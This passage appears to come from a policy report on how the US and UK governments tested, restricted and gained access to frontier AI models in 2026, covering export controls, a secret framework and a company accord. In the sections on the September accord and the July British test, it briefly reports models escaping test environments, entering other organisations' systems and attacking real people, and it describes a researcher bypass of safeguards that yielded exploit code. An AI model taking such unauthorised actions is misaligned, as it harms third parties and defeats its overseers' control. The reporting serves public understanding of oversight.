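Both assessments published in July deal with Chinese models. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and finds that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) finds that Kimi K3 is well behind the best American models at hacking. Its written findings refer to the leading American models only as a group, so readers learn little about any one of them.

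To make that comparison, the institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. So companies were apparently still providing unusual access in the summer of 2026, and the institutes were still working together. The halt affected publication more than testing.

As far as the public record shows, the pause in June stopped only the publication of reviews of American models. The US institute had already published such reviews rarely, but now it was under instruction not to. Its last full account of a pre-release test appears to be the one on OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. The best known of the evaluations it published after it was first renamed were of Chinese models.

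Findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship also disappeared from the latest evaluations, according to press reports that Khanna (2026) cited. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about this on 13 August. He pointed out that the Trump administration, in its own AI Action Plan, had told the institute to study whether Chinese models repeat the party's talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 report is weak evidence for the complaint because it was a preliminary study of hacking alone. The GLM-5.2 assessment is better evidence because it covered the model more broadly and its listed findings do not mention censorship.

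Khanna also asked why the White House had removed Burns and Fall, why it had blocked the institute's reports, and why the institute had taken documents about its testing agreements off its website. (The Commerce Department described Fall's departure as a resignation.) Quartz (2026) had reported in July that the institute removed details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The government has never published the agreements, so those details were most of what the public knew about them.

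Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. Other members of Congress have had little success getting answers from the Commerce Department. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint concerned the whole department and did not mention the institute.

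Officials had a security argument for the pause. According to the Journal, they were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a detailed report which model to use and for what. The order of 2 June also created a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, in which the National Security Agency has a leading role. Officials may have wanted to decide what was secret before publishing more.

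But the July reports weaken this argument. In them, the institute told the public that the safeguards of both Chinese models don't stop them from helping to develop cyberattacks. Since anyone can run GLM-5.2 on their own computers, that information would be more useful to an attacker than a report on a closed American model, whose developer can block users and repair the safeguards. The pattern is easier to explain if officials were also worried about the effect on American companies, though no document shows that they were.

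Budd, a Republican, supported the National Security Agency's involvement but asked that the institute be allowed to publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and companies build on its work. A partial solution would be to publish the date of each test, the methods and a general conclusion, while keeping dangerous details secret. The 2024 reports took roughly this approach to biology, where the British institute withheld its results.

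The British institute has instead become more open. It did not name the models in its first results, but in 2026 it has published named results for American models, including those in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In July it also published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. By the summer of 2026, only the British government was publishing assessments of new American models.

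### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US institute to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the institute. If that is right, the White House's role began around the time of the dispute over Burns, well before the halt in publication.

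AP gave a slightly different account in November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a transfer, because the institute remains part of the Commerce Department on paper while its staff take instructions from another office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the institute.

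Critics see a loss of independence. They told AP that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects as serious as biological weapons, and that officials could change or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be able to do this work.

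Others see a gain in influence, because an office close to the president may get more attention and perhaps more money than a small unit inside a standards agency. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. This is plausible, since a tester who finds a serious flaw two days before a launch needs a senior official to intervene, and a company is more likely to delay for the White House than for NIST.

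The institute could gain influence but lose independence. It was never independent in law, since it answers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss. Its distance from the White House protected its findings, as did NIST's reputation for technical work that both parties trust. The planned move would remove much of that distance and put the institute's senior staff under Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly stopped them from publishing. As of early November there was no sign of the extra money.

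The move also makes it less clear who decides what happens to a finding. Raman runs the institute as acting director, Lutnick heads its department, and Kratsios and Cairncross supervise its senior staff. In October Trump also appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as "AI czar" to coordinate the government's work on AI. A company that disliked a test result could appeal to any of them.

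## How the US government moved from requesting access to restricting releases

Until 2026, the US government asked AI companies for early access to their models but let them decide when to launch. That year, alarm over one model's ability to hack led it to start intervening in launches also. It first objected to a company's plans, then forced two models off the market.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the alarm of April 2026

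In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company did not put the model on general sale, but gave 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in their own software. An attacker with the same model could find those flaws too. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of them, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

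Anthropic then planned to add another 70 organisations, but the White House objected. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, officials cited national security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. The government wanted to use the model itself, and more users would have competed with it for capacity, so the doubt about computing power had little to do with safety.

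Officials were also discussing formal rules. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director met with technology companies and trade groups to talk about Mythos Preview and similar models. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) reported on 4 May that the administration was considering mandatory Pentagon safety tests for models used by federal, state and local governments. The next day the Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios called "a sharp change" for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

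President Trump planned to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the text. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks and others in the technology industry. He signed a narrower version on 2 June (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

### The executive order of 2 June

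Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary procedure for showing the government models whose hacking ability exceeds a certain level. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using the classified test and after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it under rules on confidentiality and security. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

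Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although concern about biological weapons was one of the main reasons governments started testing models.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that an intelligence agency, the NSA, would make the final decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows far more about hacking than NIST does, but it works in secret, and a company cannot read the threshold to work out whether a new model will cross it. Trump's order gave NIST's director only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary, and did not mention the US institute. A week later, officials told the institute to stop publishing its reviews, and Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who gets to review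 the most powerful models.

The order allows the government to have a covered model for up to 30 days before its developer hands it "to other trusted partners". The law firm Pillsbury reported this correctly, but The American Bazaar (2026) wrote that the 30 days come before public release.

The difference can amount to weeks. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public launch. Trump's order doesn't limit how long partners may have a model before its public release. It allows the government up to 30 days' access before the partners but sets no minimum, so a company that offered three days would comply.

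A full 30 days would still be long by past standards, but the British institute estimated in 2024 that testing the most worrying models could take at least that long.

Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeated the point and contrasted it with President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". However, the clause limits only what officials may do under that section. Departments keep the powers they already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

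### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before the launch, the company worked with the US government, the British institute, private organisations and its own staff to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. British testers therefore had access before the release, which the dates in the press reports had left unclear. There is no public record that the US government objected before the launch.

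At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it not to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world use either model without a licence. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

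Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reported that the NSA was using Mythos 5 and was among those affected. Ten days earlier, Trump had chosen the NSA to decide which models were dangerous.

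Lutnick gave no details of the danger in his letter. Officials told Anthropic verbally about a method researchers at Amazon had found for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with a copy of Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

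The government could have replied that Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, not what a more determined attacker might have got with more time. On launch day, the head of the British red team had announced that his staff were making progress towards a more general way past the safeguards. An official who believed that someone would soon find one might have preferred to act early, but Lutnick's letter did not give this reason.

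### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use to confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The government can therefore act against one company without first writing a rule for the whole industry.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American products from military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

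Both grounds are open to challenge. People who use Fable 5 send prompts and receive answers but never get a copy of the model, and the bureau said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau did not already have it. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country, including allies. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent", though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern.

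*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers the government's best argument, that giving a foreigner access to a model is much like handing over the technology inside it. This is because foreign developers can use distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to the model and training their own model on the answers. But the export rules treat ordinary finished software differently. When a company gives a foreigner in the United States a program in the form that a computer runs, the rules do not count this as an export of the technology, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

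Members of Congress also questioned the process, asking the Commerce Department on 18 June whether it had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires for some controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

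Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether Lutnick had the power to impose them. Until a court rules, other developers have to plan for the possibility that he could use that power again.

### How the controls ended and what Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. He wrote in a letter that he had found "appropriate safeguards" for these partners (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). He also wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards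 and releases", but did not explain further (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests. He could have meant that it was safe, that it served American policy, or both.

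Anthropic's only change to the product was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, trained to recognise the method in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

According to Anthropic, staff of the US institute tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The institute does not appear to have published this opinion. If Anthropic's account is correct, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led the commerce secretary to restrict the model worldwide.

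The company also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access:** "designated government partners" will get expanded access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both before broad release.
- **Information:** Anthropic will tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and let them test the repairs.
- **Resources:** it will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
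- **Industry standards:** it will work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic's promise of early access offers more than anything published about the 2024 memorandum, because it covers the safeguards and comes with staff and computing power. But it may apply to fewer models. The memorandum covered "major new models", while the new promise covers only those that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security". Anthropic did not explain who decides whether a model qualifies, or commit to a number of days of early access. It also promised testing before "broad release", so it could give a model to its Glasswing partners before the government. Under the executive order, the government gets access before the partners do.

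It is uncertain whether the government demanded these promises in exchange for lifting the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic did not describe the commitments as a condition and wrote that they built partly on work already under way. But Lutnick had mentioned the company's commitment on releases when he eased the controls on 26 June, so that commitment clearly counted in Anthropic's favour.

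### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to launch its GPT-5.6 models while Fable 5 was still off the market. It showed the government what the models could do, and officials asked it to begin with a limited release. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that three GPT-5.6 models would go first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government.

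OpenAI described this as a "short-term step" and the best path to a wider release in the following weeks. Nextgov reported that the company did not want such government reviews to become the long-term default. The German broadcaster DW also reported that OpenAI had been asked to restrict the models to vetted partners.

The arrangement closely resembled the one in the executive order, with the government seeing the models first and selected partners getting them before the public. But officials had not finished designing the framework, and nobody had published the criteria for a wider release. OpenAI also had no order to challenge, because it had agreed to a request.

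It is hard to call that agreement entirely voluntary. David Sacks said that the White House had also begun with a request to Anthropic, and that the export controls came after Amodei refused. OpenAI's managers knew this when officials approached them. They may have thought a slow launch was sensible anyway, since the company had its own reasons to worry about misuse of a strong hacking tool. Either way, a company in that position had much more to lose by refusing than it would have in 2024.

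### The unpublished framework of August

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) likewise reported that only "a select group of companies" would know how the government planned to vet models. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook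 private* (2026) reported that smaller AI developers were unhappy about this. They had good reason to be, since a small developer may one day build a covered model and would have to prepare for rules its largest competitors had already read.

The framework's testing requirements are therefore unknown. The order sets out a cyber threshold, up to 30 days of access and a role for the government in choosing partners, but outsiders do not know which agency runs the tests, whether anyone monitors a model after release, or what happens if officials and a developer disagree about a result. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues that, judging by what has leaked to the press, the framework misses many of the core concerns about AI safety. That may be true, but leaks are a poor basis for judging such a document.

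On 9 September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Brad Carson's group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praised the administration's efforts on AI but said the process "must be public". The government was still withholding the text on 30 October, and there was no public sign of a change by early December.

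### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord followed several incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

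The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure the models do not hack into systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that the company corrects any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will then assess the controls, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Finally, an independent board committee will receive reports from all of these groups and oversee the corrections.

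None of the four layers involves testing by a government. A company could choose one of the institutes as its outside evaluator, if the institute were willing, or hire a private firm. The evaluator assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", which is different from testing a model before release, and a company could pass while releasing a model that the government had never seen.

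In other ways the accord goes further than the access agreements. It covers training as well as release, so it applies to models that a company uses internally and never sells. NIST's descriptions of the memoranda leave unclear whether they cover such models. The accord also requires directors to follow up on the auditors' findings. But the companies did not promise to hold back a model that failed, although in Seoul in 2024 they had promised to do so for risks beyond their own thresholds.

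*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord created no new legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. No such law appears to have followed by early December. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

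### Whether access is still voluntary

The five measures of summer and autumn 2026 differ in legal force, and most of them have little to do with an institute's tests.

| Measure | Can a company refuse? | Is the text public? | Who tests or monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Yes | Yes | Government agencies, with the NSA setting the cyber threshold |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | No | Only because Bloomberg published the letter | No testing required; the US institute examined the safeguards |
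| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | Yes, but at a risk | No | OpenAI and selected partners, after a preview for the government |
| Framework, August | Officially yes | No | Unknown |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Yes, and signatories face no legal penalty | Yes | The companies and auditors they choose |

A company still has the formal right to refuse access, but every developer has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its flagship model within three days of launch. The law firm Taft predicted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that participation might become an industry norm, and the events of that summer support the prediction. Meta had no announced agreement with the US institute in May, but the AI Now Institute lists it among the companies taking part in the framework. Meta may have joined because it feared the government,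 or simply because it was curious about the rules, which only participants could read.

However, Anthropic lost its models because it rejected a demand made after Fable 5's launch, not because it had withheld a model from the government. It had worked with US officials on pre-release testing for nearly two years and had let them attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Companies that had given the US institute no access at all suffered no comparable penalty. The lesson for developers is to do what the White House asks once it is worried about a model, not necessarily to hand over every model for testing.

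The strongest argument for the government's new power is its speed. When officials believed that Fable 5 was dangerous, they had it taken off the market the same evening, without waiting for Congress. Anthropic fixed the specific weakness and promised more access than before. No access agreement had produced such a result, and voluntary testing is of limited use in an emergency if the company can ignore the tester's warnings.

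But a power to stop releases is a dependable safety check only if officials use it on dangerous models and not on others. Nothing on the public record gives much confidence that they will. Officials had access to Fable 5 before the launch but acted only after another company sent them a report. They restricted it for behaviour that, according to Anthropic, could be reproduced by older models on sale, which they did not restrict. Anthropic wrote that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases if it were applied to everyone, but the government did not apply it that widely.

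Export law is also badly suited to the job. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality on 12 June, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital could not. The government also cannot use such a letter to recall a Chinese model that anyone can download, even if its abilities are similar.

Unpublished criteria are also a problem when the government uses them against a company it is in conflict with. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, and a federal judge had blocked parts of that designation in March. No public document links the dispute to the export controls, but a link cannot be ruled out because Lutnick has not explained his reasons. The White House had promised in its June fact sheet that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

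The Next Web argued that classified tests, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview amount to an approval system that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret, but not the procedure. Without revealing any test questions, the government could say which official decides, how long a decision takes, what kind of evidence can stop a release and how a company can appeal.

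Anthropic made a similar request on the night it switched off its models. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

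## How Britain lost early access in September 2026 and regained it

After Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June 2026, no known US order stopped American companies from sharing new models with British testers. Anthropic had been giving the UK institute models before launch since at least June 2024, and OpenAI since at least December 2024. In September, Anthropic released its strongest model without British testing, and it emerged that a White House office had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. By mid-October the White House had reportedly dropped the request.

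### Two launches in the first week of September

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. In a test on known flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

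About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before launch. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

Mythos 5.1 cannot have been the first major model that a company kept from the institute before launch, because Google has said that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in 2025. The Financial Times had reported that it was the first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. That fits the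 known record, although the institute has never published a full list of its tests.

Anthropic did give other outside testers access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access for 10 business days and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and let it interview a member of staff. Three private testing organisations attacked the safeguards of Fable 5.1, and one of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on it. In its accounts of this work, Anthropic mentions no government body. The Financial Times reported that "comparable" American organisations had received the model, which could mean the US institute, METR or both.

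OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic's launch. A spokesperson for the Cabinet Office, which supports the British prime minister, told ITPro that the institute had tested Astra before its release. In January, Narayan had refused to give Parliament this kind of information about any company. The government was evidently willing to name a model when it needed to show that its institute still had access.

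The institute could not make up for the missed test of Mythos 5.1 by using the public version, Fable 5.1. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request about hacking, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. British testers using an ordinary account could have attacked the new safeguards, but their measurements of hacking ability would mostly have reflected Opus 4.8.

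### The American request

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross leads. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, Stan wrote. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not answer questions from Politico or Bloomberg.

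The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The concern was reasonable to a degree, since a model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired them, and every additional group with access is another possible source of leaks. But keeping the model from a few specialists in an allied government reduced the risk very little, because on 1 September Anthropic had released the same underlying model to the public, behind safeguards, and to private partners with fewer of them.

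A request to wait can also use up all the time available for British testing. Suppose a company has a model ready 30 days before launch and US agencies spend 25 days reviewing it. The UK institute would have five days left, enough for its quickest automated tests but not for the weeks of expert work it planned for the most worrying models. If the American review took the full 30 days, the institute would get the model on launch day.

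On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It is less certain that the institute was unable to test these models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit, but it relied on Politico's account of the request and had no reply from either company. American officials could also have finished their reviews early enough to leave time for a short British test.

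### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions.

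According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. It reported that the institute would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The mention of Google DeepMind is puzzling because Politico had named only the other two companies. If Google DeepMind also held models back, it did so less than a year after promising the institute "priority technical access" in a signed memorandum. The Telegraph may have just been listing the institute's main partners.

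The White House has not explained its change of mind. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the administration was already asking more of the companies than it had in the summer. The two governments still disagreed about regulation. Trump had praised AI companies' "self-policing", and Narayan was preparing a speech for 12 October, less than two weeks later, warning that they could not be left to regulate themselves.

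The evidence for the main events varies in quality:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a British test | On record: the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after a British test | On record: Cabinet Office spokesperson |
| Date unknown | The US cyber office asks both companies to hold back new models | Unnamed American and British officials |
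| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna come out, reportedly without a British test | Releases on record; lack of access inferred from the reported request |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has withdrawn the request | Press report; Narayan later said on record that he was confident of access |

### Why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has not publicly given a reason, but the best-supported explanation is that it was doing what the White House wanted. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. According to Stan, Politico reported that the company appeared to have agreed to the request. Butcher wrote that an American order had prompted the restriction. In July, Constantin (2026)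 had already reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. Butcher places the American order in September, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and would have had to give British testers access in August. The order can explain the decision only if officials had given it, or hinted at it, by then. Ticong also notes that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations too, yet the UK institute was able to test it.

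Anthropic may also have kept Mythos 5.1 from foreign testers on its own initiative, before anyone in Washington asked it to. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift, with American AI companies aligning themselves with the Trump administration. This explanation overlaps with the first, since a company can choose whether to agree to a request. Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to avoid another dispute with the administration, which had forced it to withdraw its two best models in June.

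A third possibility is that Anthropic was reacting to the institute's findings about Mythos 5, which had attacked real people and organisations during a British test in July. The institute published its report on 4 August, four weeks before the launch of Mythos 5.1. But there is no public evidence of retaliation, and later events make it less likely. On 23 October Anthropic published its own study of the incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside a further investigation by the institute. OpenAI's model had also misbehaved in the July test, yet OpenAI let the institute test Astra a few weeks after the report. However, the institute had blamed OpenAI's model for far fewer of the unauthorised actions, so OpenAI had less reason to retaliate.

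The July incident could have given Anthropic a more innocent reason to hold back a stronger model. After it, Anthropic paused some external cyber tests and tightened its containment and monitoring, Ticong reported. The institute's own mistakes had contributed to the incident, so Anthropic could reasonably have wanted better precautions first. Neither side has said that this happened. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in the week of the Financial Times story, so Anthropic was not refusing every foreign government body.

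Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of its runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute had discovered the original behaviour and was well placed to check that claim before launch. Without that check, the public had to rely on Anthropic's word.

### Whether the request was standing policy

The American official who spoke to Politico said that holding models back "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". GPT-6 Astra looks like a counterexample, since the British institute tested it before release at about the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without its testing.

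The two accounts can be reconciled. Politico described a rule about which government gets a model first, and OpenAI could have followed it by giving Astra to American agencies in August and to the British institute afterwards. Mythos 5.1 might then have missed its British test because the American review was still under way on 1 September. Checking this would require the dates on which each government received each model, which neither has published.

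Even on that reading, the policy was new. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a launch in advance. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Fable 5 after working with both the US government and the UK institute in the weeks before launch, and there is no sign that British testers had to wait for the Americans. The official's phrase "every new frontier model" therefore probably covers only the models of that summer.

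The rule may be part of the August framework for testing models, which the White House had still not released in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company taking part in the framework might have known about such a rule for weeks, and British officials may have known too. But the public learned of it from an anonymous official, after at least one launch had gone ahead without a British test.

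### How Britain got access back

Britain regained access by persuading the White House, which had promised it nothing. No law entitled the British institute to a model, and Britain had no published contract that it could enforce. Anthropic's memorandum with the British government did not promise access, so the company broke none of its published terms. The companies could not have restored access by themselves without defying the White House, less than three months after the export controls on Anthropic.

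In September, as far as is known, the companies faced only a request from the US government. A binding contract with Britain would have given them a reason to refuse it or to ask for a formal order. The White House would then have had to name a legal power and defend its use, as it did in June. Because access was voluntary, officials could stop it without issuing an order that a company or an ally could challenge. A contract would not have protected Britain if Lutnick had imposed export controls again, because Anthropic would have had to obey them whatever it had promised the institute.

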